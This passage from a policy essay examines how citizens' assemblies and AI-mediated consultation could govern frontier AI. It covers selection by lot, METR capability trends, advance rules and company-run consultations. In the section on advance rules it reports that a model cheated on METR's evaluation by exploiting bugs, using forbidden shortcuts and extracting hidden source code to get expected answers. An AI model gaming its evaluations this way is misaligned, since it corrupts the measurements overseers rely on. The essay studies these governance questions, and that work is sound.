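A lottery can give individuals equal chances of selection and still restrict who serves together. In the original case, a program could put the eight graduates into four fixed pairs and give each pair a one-in-four chance. Every graduate would have a 25% chance, but Anna would always serve with Ben and never with Carla. The algorithm in *Maximally Random Sortition* spreads the chances over as many panels as possible, so all 28 possible pairs of graduates would be equally likely. It also leaves the programmer less discretion, because the quotas and any target for individual chances fully determine the lottery.

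Unequal chances of selection give people a reason to lie. If one graduate pretends to have no degree, three people compete for the two non-graduate seats. Her chance rises from 25% to 67%, and that of each real non-graduate falls from 100% to 67%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats this as a further reason to keep chances as equal as possible. Organisers can ask for proof of age or address, but they can't check whether somebody is really sceptical about AI. A quota for attitudes therefore corrects one bias but lets activists or developers' employees improve their chances by claiming whichever attitude they guess is scarce.

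To let the public check the selection, organisers can publish a numbered list of panels that meet the quotas, with the names removed, and draw a number in public. Viewers can then see that nobody chose the final panel, even if they don't understand the algorithm that made the list.

### Replacing members who drop out

Months may pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members leave in the meantime. In the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, five of the original 158 members withdrew and one died, according to the assembly's *How members were selected*. The organisers replaced them by opening more envelopes from the same districts. Only one member resigned after that, although the work lasted most of a year.

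Other assemblies lose more people. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates in 22 Canadian and three American assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education were disproportionately likely to drop out. Likely reasons include illness, a change of shift or a babysitter who cancels, which are harder to cope with on a low income. An assembly that matches the census when its members are drawn may therefore no longer match it when they meet.

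Organisers usually keep some alternates ready, but they have to choose them before knowing who will leave. Assos and colleagues use past data to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their program then simulates many possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. On data from real assemblies, this worked better than methods similar to those organisers use now. The program can't help if the pool is too small. In the case with ten volunteers, both non-graduates are already on the panel, so nobody could replace either one.

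The method also assumes that members drop out independently of each other. That is reasonable for a city, where one member's illness is unrelated to another's. In a world assembly, a war or a government ban could remove all of a country's members at once, so organisers should choose alternates from several places.

### A hundred seats for eight billion people

A world assembly with 100 seats allocated by population would give a country one seat for about every 82 million people. The table uses the United Nations' population estimates for 2025 and the eleven leading developers identified earlier, five American and six Chinese.

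| Country | Share of world population | Seats | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 18 | 0 |
| China | 17.2% | 17 | 6 |
| United States | 4.2% | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil | 2.6% | 3 | 0 |
| All other countries | 48.7% | 49 | 0 |

The two countries that build nearly all frontier AI would have 21 of the 100 seats. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would have four. If the assembly is meant to give everyone affected a say, this allocation is fair, because building AI doesn't entitle a country to extra votes on its effects. But the assembly would need the US government's help to change what American developers do, and a senator could easily dismiss a body with 96 foreign members.

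Small countries would often have no member in a world assembly chosen by lot. With 100 members, a country needs about 82 million people to get one seat on average, and only about twenty countries have that many. A country of eight million would have no member in about nine draws out of ten. The European Parliament gives small states extra seats, so Malta has six and Germany 96, although Germany has well over a hundred times as many people. A world assembly that guaranteed every country a seat would need more than 190 members before it could give India a second one.

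A hundred people are also too few to measure world opinion precisely. For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on an evenly divided question is about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 9.8 percentage points for 100 members and 15.5 for 40. For the 18 Indian members it is 23 points, so their votes would reveal little about what Indians think. These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to serve. If some decline, self-selection adds an error that enlarging the assembly doesn't reduce.

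Such errors can easily change the result of a vote. If the public favours a proposal by 55% to 45%, a majority of a random group of 100 will oppose it about 13% of the time, and a majority of a random group of 40 will oppose it about 21% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority helps, because a random group of 100 would almost never support a proposal by that margin if most of the public opposed it.

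Sampling error affects an assembly's arguments less than its votes, because one person is enough to make a point. If a faulty algorithm had refused 5% of people a loan or a job, the chance of at least one of them being in a randomly selected assembly would be over 99% with 100 members and 87% with 40. Once that person has described what happened, the other members can weigh it, however many of them share the experience. Organisers should therefore pay more attention to an assembly's reasons than to a narrow vote. But a point has no effect unless the other members hear and understand it, which is much harder in a group that speaks a dozen languages.

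### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis is the best available test of whether a world assembly can work. Civil-society organisations set it up without a mandate from any government and asked its members how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". They met online for 68 hours between October and December 2021, and each received $600.

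The selection began with a lottery of places. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, favouring areas with more people, according to the main evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023). China and India got 18 points each and the United States got five. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, but none were in the Pacific islands, where rising seas threaten some countries' existence.

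At each point, a local organisation called a community host looked for candidates within 200 kilometres, usually finding four to six, which produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery then chose one person per point, so that the whole group would match the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change. The match was close. Half of the members were women, and 60% considered climate change a global crisis, compared with 59% of people worldwide. The largest gap was in education, where 21% of members had studied until the age of 20 or later, compared with a target of 16%. The Global Assembly (2022) reports in its own summary that it filled 99 of the 100 seats and that 98 members stayed to the end.

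The weak point was the hosts' search for candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, but some members had met their hosts at language classes or worked with them, and others called them friends. Covid-19 restrictions kept hosts from knocking on doors in many places, and one Latin American host considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. The lottery therefore chose places at random, but the selection of people was much less random. People with no connection to a charity or community group had a smaller chance of serving, and the quotas didn't measure that.

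Language was another problem, because the organisers worked in English and 64% of the members needed a translator. Some translators were skilled, but others reduced a long personal story to one sentence. A South Asian member heard one give opinions that the speaker hadn't expressed. Several members felt intimidated because they didn't speak English, and English speakers appeared to dominate. In one session, members had to compare their proposals with the results of a UN summit, using an automatic translation they had only just received. An English-speaking member objected that this was unfair to everyone else.

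AI could now translate much of this material quickly and cheaply. It is less reliable in languages with little written text to learn from, and global institutions already overlook many people who speak them. A good human translator can also explain what a speaker takes for granted. An assembly on AI could use both AI and human translators, and let members who share a language deliberate together before they meet the others.

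Members also had trouble with technology and time. Some borrowed generators because of power cuts, and one woman rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to join a session from her host's village, then returned for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The evaluators deliberately interviewed disadvantaged members, so the average member probably had less difficulty. But members who struggle to stay connected can't take part on equal terms, even if the group as a whole matches the world's population.

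Curato and colleagues also found less variety in what members said than in who they were. About 40% had told recruiters that climate change wasn't a global crisis, or that they didn't know whether it was, yet neither outright denial nor deep criticism of capitalism came up in the discussions the evaluators studied. Some doubters may have changed their minds, and others may never have denied the science. But many members treated the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers, which would discourage anyone from contradicting the experts. An assembly on AI could have the same problem if the people who admire the technology, or fear it most, keep quiet after the first briefing.

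Of the members who answered a survey, 97% called the experience very or quite valuable. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the assembly, and members presented a draft declaration on the first day of COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. But the evaluators found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy, and two of the organisers, Claire Mellier and Rich Wilson, agreed that its impact was probably limited.

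The evaluators give several reasons. No public authority had promised to respond, and the organisers knew more about running assemblies than about climate negotiations. The question was so broad that members gave broad answers, such as that governments should enforce the Paris Agreement and do so fairly. Members also didn't approve the final declaration until 18 December, five weeks after the summit had ended. An assembly on frontier AI would have a better chance if it advised a named institution on a specific decision and finished before that decision was due.

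## Fitting deliberation to the speed of AI development

The Global Assembly finished five weeks too late for the climate summit it had hoped to influence. Climate negotiators meet every year, so they can still consider a late report at the next summit. An assembly on frontier AI might not get another chance, because the developer may have released the model in question and trained its successor by the time the assembly reports.

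### Too late, too few questions, too few people

The objection that assemblies are too slow for AI combines three claims: they finish too late, they can't cover enough questions, and they can't include enough people.

The most familiar complaint about citizens' assemblies is that their recommendations would come too late. An assembly of average length takes about fifteen months from the first conversation to the final report, and if its recommendations need a law, a legislature then has to pass one. Legislatures are slow even without assemblies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before the Act came into force in August 2024.

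A country could handle more questions by running more assemblies at once. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each release gets its own fifteen-month assembly. Twenty assemblies would start every year, so 25 would be running at any time (20 × 1.25 years). At £750,000 each, the top of the British range, each year's twenty would cost £15 million, which a rich country could easily afford. Finding enough independent experts to brief them all would be harder. Running more assemblies also wouldn't shorten the fifteen months between each question and its report.

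Those twenty assemblies would seat about 2,000 people a year. If all the members were American, an American adult would have roughly a 1 in 2,200 chance of serving over sixty years. Nearly everyone else would know the assemblies only from the news.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A chatbot can question a million people in a week, but most of them will have had little time to learn about the subject. A jury that meets for four days reports sooner than an assembly, but it has to cover less.

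### How far AI moves in twenty-one months

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology changes. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months.

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

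If an assembly takes nine months, which would be quick, and the legislature takes another twelve to pass a law, *T* is 21 months. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold (2^(21/4)), and one that doubles every three months grows 128-fold (2^7).

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The table compares that estimate with slower and faster ones.

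| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 | About 10-fold |
| 130.8 days | METR's estimate since 2023 | About 30-fold |
| 4 months | The same trend, rounded | About 38-fold |
| 3 months | Hypothetical | 128-fold |
| 65.4 days | Hypothetical, if progress since 2023 had doubled in speed | About 880-fold |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the estimated doubling time since 2023 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in either direction would put the growth between 22-fold and 43-fold.

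The last row reflects more recent evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Doubling the speed halves the doubling time, which squares the growth, so 30-fold becomes nearly 900-fold. That figure shows how sensitive the calculation is to the pace of progress. It isn't a forecast, because METR's assessment covers one developer and the speed-up may not carry over to task length.

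An assembly's briefing can go out of date while its members are still reading it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revisits a forecast she made on 14 January. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, METR had put the next version at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative. If the horizon grew 30-fold between an assembly's first session and its law taking effect, members who had learned that AI could do five hours of programming might see the law applied to AI that could do 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

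More of the growth happens during lawmaking than during the assembly. At METR's estimate since 2023, growth would be about 4.3-fold over nine months of assembly and about 7-fold over twelve months of lawmaking, which multiply to 30-fold. Cutting the assembly to five weeks would reduce the total to about 8-fold, and abolishing it would still leave 7-fold. Anyone who wants faster public decisions should therefore look for ways to act without a new law each time.

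### What task length leaves out

A 30-fold increase in horizon doesn't make AI 30 times as useful or as dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are well specified, and a computer can score most of them. The human times METR records come from people who are new to the project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

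Work inside the developers is messier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The extrapolation put the leading horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, it would grow about 3.4-fold in 21 months.

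Naam's critics reply that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is still too large to ignore. An assembly that heard only the benchmark result would get a misleading picture of what AI can do in an ordinary office.

METR has tried to test judgment more directly by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline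 above the bar" within a year, so weakness at judgment may not last long either.

Delay does the most damage to recommendations that depend on what models can't yet do. If an assembly recommends letting companies use AI agents without supervision because the agents can do only small jobs, a twofold increase in task length might be enough reason to reconsider. Even a 30-fold increase gives members little reason to reconsider a recommendation that a chatbot must never pretend to be human. Even a perfect measure of capability is therefore not enough for an assembly to work out which of its recommendations will go out of date.

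### Years, months, weeks and minutes

Decisions about frontier AI also differ in how soon somebody has to make them. The table gives rough times, with invented examples.

| Decision | Time available | Example | What citizens could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Years | May a developer build a model that it can't reliably switch off? | Deliberate in a full assembly |
| Threshold | Months | Which test results should delay a release? | Deliberate in a jury or standing panel |
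| Release | Weeks | Does this model exceed the threshold? | Set the conditions beforehand |
| Incident | Minutes or hours | Should an operator shut down a model that has entered another company's network? | Limit the operator's powers beforehand and review their use afterwards |

Even specialists struggle to keep up with model releases. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days. Measuring a model's time horizon alone usually takes one or two weeks, because the tests often break and people have to check suspicious results. A citizens' jury given the same ten days would have to deliberate before the evaluators had finished.

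Citizens' assemblies are therefore too slow to approve individual releases or handle incidents. Their slowness is much less of a problem for setting principles. It is harder to say whether they should set thresholds, which involve values that citizens can judge but depend on capabilities that change every few months.

### Standing panels

A standing panel saves time because its members are already recruited and know the basics. Recruiting a new assembly takes about two months, and its members then need several sessions to learn them. A panel that already knows what an evaluation is could take up a new question within days. Similarly, the permanent citizens' council in Ostbelgien can choose topics without waiting for anyone to convene it.

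In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes parallel panels on safety, the economic transition, rights and justice, and shared global resources, with a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. This would let citizens cover more questions, and Vergne expects that panels able to reconvene quickly would keep up with the technology. But he has no example of a standing panel that has done this for AI. His main examples, the French climate convention and the European Citizens' Panels, recruited new members for each subject.

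In a permanent assembly, lobbyists also have time to get to know the members, who gradually become less like the public they are supposed to resemble. After two years of briefings, a bus driver may judge AI more like a regulator than like other bus drivers. Replacing a third of the members each year, as Aytac suggests for his citizen boards, slows both effects.

Organisers could also recruit 300 people by lottery, teach them all the basics in advance, and draw a jury of 40 for each new question. If a lobbyist befriended one of the 300, that person would have only a 13% chance of serving on the next jury. The organisers would have to update everyone's training every few months and pay the 260 people not serving to stay available.

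### Short juries

A citizens' jury typically meets for four days over five weeks. Including four months of preparation, the process takes a little over five months, during which METR's horizon would grow about 2.3-fold at the rate since 2023. If organisers drew jurors from a trained pool and had a question ready, they might need only the five weeks, in which the horizon would grow by about a fifth.

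A jury saves time mostly by shortening preparation and the gaps between meetings, but it also has far fewer days to deliberate than an assembly, and Newig found that this increases the risk of undue influence by experts. Four days may be enough to decide how long a developer should wait after a worrying test result, but probably not whether it should build such models at all. Jurors asked only about the wait may seem to have accepted that the developer should build them.

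A jury could state in its report which questions it had left open. For example, jurors who recommended a 60-day delay could add that they had not considered whether 60 days of further testing would make the model safe. A full assembly could then take up the questions that juries repeatedly left open.

### Advance rules

An advance rule is an agreement made beforehand about what must happen if a stated condition is met. It lets people deliberate slowly about a decision that others will have to make quickly. For example, a household that decides in January to leave whenever the river reaches three metres doesn't have to debate the decision during a flood.

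A rule for frontier AI might require a developer to delay a model's release for 60 days if an independent evaluator finds that the model can complete cyberattack tasks of a certain length half the time. A panel of citizens would then decide whether to extend the delay. The rule has to specify the test, who runs it, and what happens if the model reaches the threshold or the evaluator doesn't finish.

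Members would also need to set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous, because testing takes time. Suppose they consider a horizon of 100 hours dangerous. Evaluators test the developer's best model every 90 days and need another 60 days to check the results and put the delay into effect. If the model passes the trigger the day after a test, 150 days can pass before the delay takes effect. The safe trigger is the dangerous level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is this lag and *d* is the time the horizon takes to double.

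With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the horizon grows about 2.2-fold in 150 days, so the trigger should be 45 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, the horizon grows about 4.9-fold over the same period and the trigger falls to 20 hours. More frequent tests would allow a higher trigger. The members choose the dangerous level, and specialists can calculate the trigger from it.

Uncertain measurements make such a rule much harder to apply. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both triggers. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Members would have to decide whether the rule applies when the best estimate crosses the trigger or as soon as the top of the confidence interval does.

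Models can also distort the test's results by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts, in one case extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. If a rule didn't include a method for counting them, whoever analysed the results would decide the outcome.

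Who judges whether the condition has been met can therefore matter as much as the condition itself, because two competent organisations with access to much of the same evidence could reasonably disagree. For example, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

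The public can't easily settle such a dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's acceleration. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. But under a binding rule, an evaluator whom the developer can't dismiss should see everything and publish at least the verdict. Assembly members could also decide that a missing or disputed verdict counts as a warning, so a developer gains nothing by delaying the test.

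Every rule should have a review date, and a year may be too long to wait. At METR's rate since 2023, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. Members could ask for a review after every two doublings or every nine months, whichever comes first, and whenever evaluators conclude that the test no longer measures anything useful.

They should also decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the rule lapses, developers who dislike it benefit from delay, but if it continues, a bad restriction may remain after the reason for it has gone. An intermediate option is to extend the rule by six months and require the legislature to vote before it expires.

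### Delegation to officials

Nobody can write a rule for every incident, so officials will need some discretion. An assembly can set limits on that discretion in advance, as Xiyue suggests. Members might, for example, require a judge's approval to extend an emergency suspension, and have a citizens' panel review the whole episode within a month.

Delegating decisions to officials is the fastest remedy, and it keeps technical decisions with people who can interpret the technical evidence. But it weakens the assembly. If the members tell officials to act whenever a model is "unacceptably dangerous", the officials decide nearly everything. More precise instructions leave officials less discretion but are more likely to fail in a situation nobody imagined.

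Officials may also have interests of their own. Those who now deal with frontier developers in the United States answer to a president who has threatened to punish companies for slowing down. If an assembly relied on these officials to order a pause, they might never do so. The assembly could require officials to publish a reason whenever they decline to use a power, so that the public can see when they choose not to act.

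These remedies work best together. A full assembly could set a principle every few years, a standing panel could update the thresholds, and officials could apply them to individual models. This would answer most of the complaint about lateness and some of the complaint about capacity. It would do very little for inclusion, since still only a few hundred people would take part directly.

### Landemore's three tiers

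In her August 2026 essay, Landemore proposes a three-tier plan that starts with the format that reaches the most people and adds deliberation as time allows.

| Tier | What happens | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-mediated consultation | AI models ask people around the world what they want from AI and draft a joint statement | A draft within months | Participants don't talk to each other |
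| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI facilitators | Slower, but meant to fit a short timeline | It is harder to organise and excludes people without a good connection |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly concludes | Several years | It may finish too late |

The consultation would ask what people want the technology to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Landemore would report the answers by region as well as worldwide, so that a global average didn't hide differences such as a preference for individual privacy in one place and for economic development in another. Participants in the next tier could replace the models' draft, and the final global assembly could ratify, amend or discard what the earlier tiers produced.

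Having the public produce a draft before the assemblies begin is sensible if nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives in a year, the public will already have a draft, whereas planners who began with the assemblies would have produced nothing. The assemblies would have time to correct the draft if transformative AI takes ten years.

Companies can almost certainly run the consultation quickly, since Anthropic has already had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 of its users in a week. However, the finished document would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. She hopes governments would exclude those who refuse to take part from joint safety research and favourable chip deals, but the governments would first have to agree to do so.

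If the danger is a few years away, a document that takes decades to become influential will come much too late, even if it is finished by spring. The plan would answer the speed objection better if a government or developer promised beforehand to act on the first draft, perhaps by adopting its clearest prohibitions as temporary rules until an assembly could review them.

### What experiments show about AI mediation

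The strongest evidence that AI can help people find common ground comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Bakker was the first to suggest to Landemore's circle that AI models could help draft a global constitution for AI.

The system consists of two language models. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, and the other predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statements with the best predicted support. Members rate these and criticise the winner in writing, and the models use the criticisms to revise it.

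The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Participants' views moved closer together after the process, but not when people simply exchanged opinions without a mediator. An online assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

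The 56% to 44% preference for the machine is real but modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators. The system might do worse against an experienced facilitator. But a consultation with a million people could not realistically put a professional in every group, and the machine clearly did better than having no mediator.

The Habermas Machine is designed to produce one statement that everybody can accept, but a consultation can also produce several. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues used a language model to turn people's written opinions into a set of five statements, chosen so that every large enough group would have one that suited it. In a test with 100 people, 93 felt that the set represented them mostly or perfectly. For a global consultation, five conflicting statements might be more useful than one vague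 agreement, because an assembly could see which disagreements it had to resolve.

AI can also support a discussion without writing its conclusions. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans for online conversations with someone who disagreed with them about gun control. In some pairs, a model offered one person politer ways to phrase a message before sending it. The partners of people who received these suggestions reported better conversations, although nobody's opinion on gun control shifted much. Suggesting politer wording is a more modest use of AI than drafting a constitution, but it lets participants make their own arguments.

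None of these experiments gave participants any power or asked them to settle a question on which powerful companies had a position. People may find it easier to accept a well-written compromise that has no practical consequences.

### Lost minorities

A model that summarises a million answers in a few pages has to leave out nearly everything. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every such compression determines what institutions learn. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may file them under "community impact" or drop them.

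An assembly member who holds a rare view can object when a draft ignores it, as one juror did with sticky notes at the British jury on embryo editing. When people's comments are summarized instead, they may never find out that the summary left their views out.

Models may also skew the result. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected values more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She accepts that an unchecked draft could present one culture's outlook as the world's.

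Her answer is to let people correct the draft in the slower tiers. She also suggests having several models debate it, because outsiders can't see how a single model turns the public's answers into a text, and disagreements between models might leave a record. The debate could also help when one model misreads an answer and another corrects it. It would do little about a bias that all the models share, and the investigation suggests that many do. Only people from the societies concerned can reliably catch such a bias, which is a strong reason to continue past the first tier.

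Organisers can test a summary before relying on it. Weinberg recommends returning drafts to participants for correction, and using a summarising tool only if independent tests show that it preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do. Noveck would also let anyone trace a conclusion back to the comments behind it. In a large consultation, organisers could add a few hundred test answers to the real ones and check how many of the test ideas appear in the summary. These checks take time, so a consultation that uses them will be slower than one that publishes the model's summary without checking it.

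### Developers' tools and the limits of consensus

The first tier of Landemore's proposal relies on the companies whose power prompted it. They would control the models used to ask the questions, the platforms that reach the public, and the software that writes the summary. A developer could influence the result without falsifying anything, for example by asking people what they want from AI before asking whether they want it at all, or by grouping demands for a pause with other "safety concerns".

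Weinberg proposes building public, open-source tools and giving public institutions the staff to inspect them. He notes that there is no international standard yet for AI used in deliberation, and that governments often fail to use even the audit rights in their contracts. Building this capacity would take years, so the plan would run into the same problem of speed it was supposed to solve. In the short term, a university or a statistics agency could write the questions, hold the original answers and run them through models from competing developers, including open-weight models on its own computers. The companies would then help reach participants without determining the conclusions.

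Other critics object to the whole approach, arguing that relying on faster summaries and better translation treats democracy as an engineering problem, when the real dispute is about who owns the technology and who profits from it. Participants in the Habermas Machine respond to statements but never argue with one another, so any change in their views doesn't come from being persuaded by another citizen. The critics also share Farrell and Han's worry that participants have no lasting organisation behind them.

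*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tension between enlarging deliberation and keeping it authentic. Some conflicts have no wording that both sides should accept. If translators want compensation from the companies that trained on their work, and the companies refuse, a statement supporting "fair treatment for creators" may win wide approval without settling the dispute. A system that rewards agreement will tend to favor such statements.

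The consultation could also displace the slower deliberation it is meant to prepare for. A draft that a billion people had supposedly endorsed would be hard to replace, and a government that liked it might see no need to pay for the assemblies. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes fixed. That might be more likely if a rule set at the outset made the draft expire after eighteen months unless an assembly had reviewed it.

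## Judging assemblies and consultations run by AI companies

Landemore wants AI companies to run the first tier of her plan, and they already have some practice. Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked members of the public how AI models or other products should behave. Most of these exercises were surveys, and only Meta's came close to being mini-publics.

Asking who set the question, chose the participants, paid, published the results, and had to respond to them can help readers judge any company-run consultation. A company that controls the first four can influence the answer, and a company with no duty to respond can ignore it. A mini-public must also select its members by lottery and have them deliberate together.

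### Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. In 2023 its employees had written those principles themselves, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, tested what would happen if about a thousand Americans supplied the principles instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

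1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. On a platform called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
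4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both groups.
5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
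7. In training, a grader model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The developers then trained the chatbot to give more answers of that kind.

The score in step 4 is the share of one group that agrees with a statement, multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and the statement is included. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree, the score is only 0.475 and the statement is left out, although about 79% of all participants would support it if the larger group made up 65% of them, roughly as it did here.

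No statement could pass with less than 72% support in either group, a much stricter threshold than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the software formed the groups from voting patterns, so the rule protected only minorities large enough to make up a group. A statement opposed by 5% of participants and supported by everyone else would still pass, even if all the opponents belonged to the smaller group.

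The threshold also removed the hardest choices. One statement would have put the common good above individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups disagreed about them. The public constitution therefore contains principles that hardly anyone disputes, and Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

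The organisers made many other choices that affected the result. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had been confused. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people discuss a product than have heard of it, and those who do may well like or fear it more. The moderators also rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, since a new constitution couldn't give the model the means to do so. Participants could influence what the chatbot said, but not what Anthropic built or when it released it.

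Rewording also changed the meaning of some statements. The prohibition "The AI should not say racist things" became a comparison, "Choose the response that is least racist," which a grader can satisfy by picking the milder of two racist answers.

### What the comparison of models measured

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, to test whether the public's principles made a difference. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The table gives the main results.

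| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 points | 8 ± 9 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 points | 22 ± 9 points |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Less bias in all nine categories | More bias |
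| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group | Higher |

The ratings are Elo scores based on people's side-by-side comparisons of two models' answers. A gap of 22 points means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier account of the experiment, reports no significant difference. It is unclear which model did better, because the text of Huang and colleagues' paper calls the measure harmlessness and its table calls it harmfulness.

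The clearest result is the reduction in bias, which was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as small. Oddly, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers to political questions that were less like the public's. Huang and colleagues suggest that it declined to give an opinion more often, which would fit the public's wish for impartiality.

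None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. A model could score well on stereotypes and still violate the principle about clear and concise answers. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on the same training method, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts. It now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

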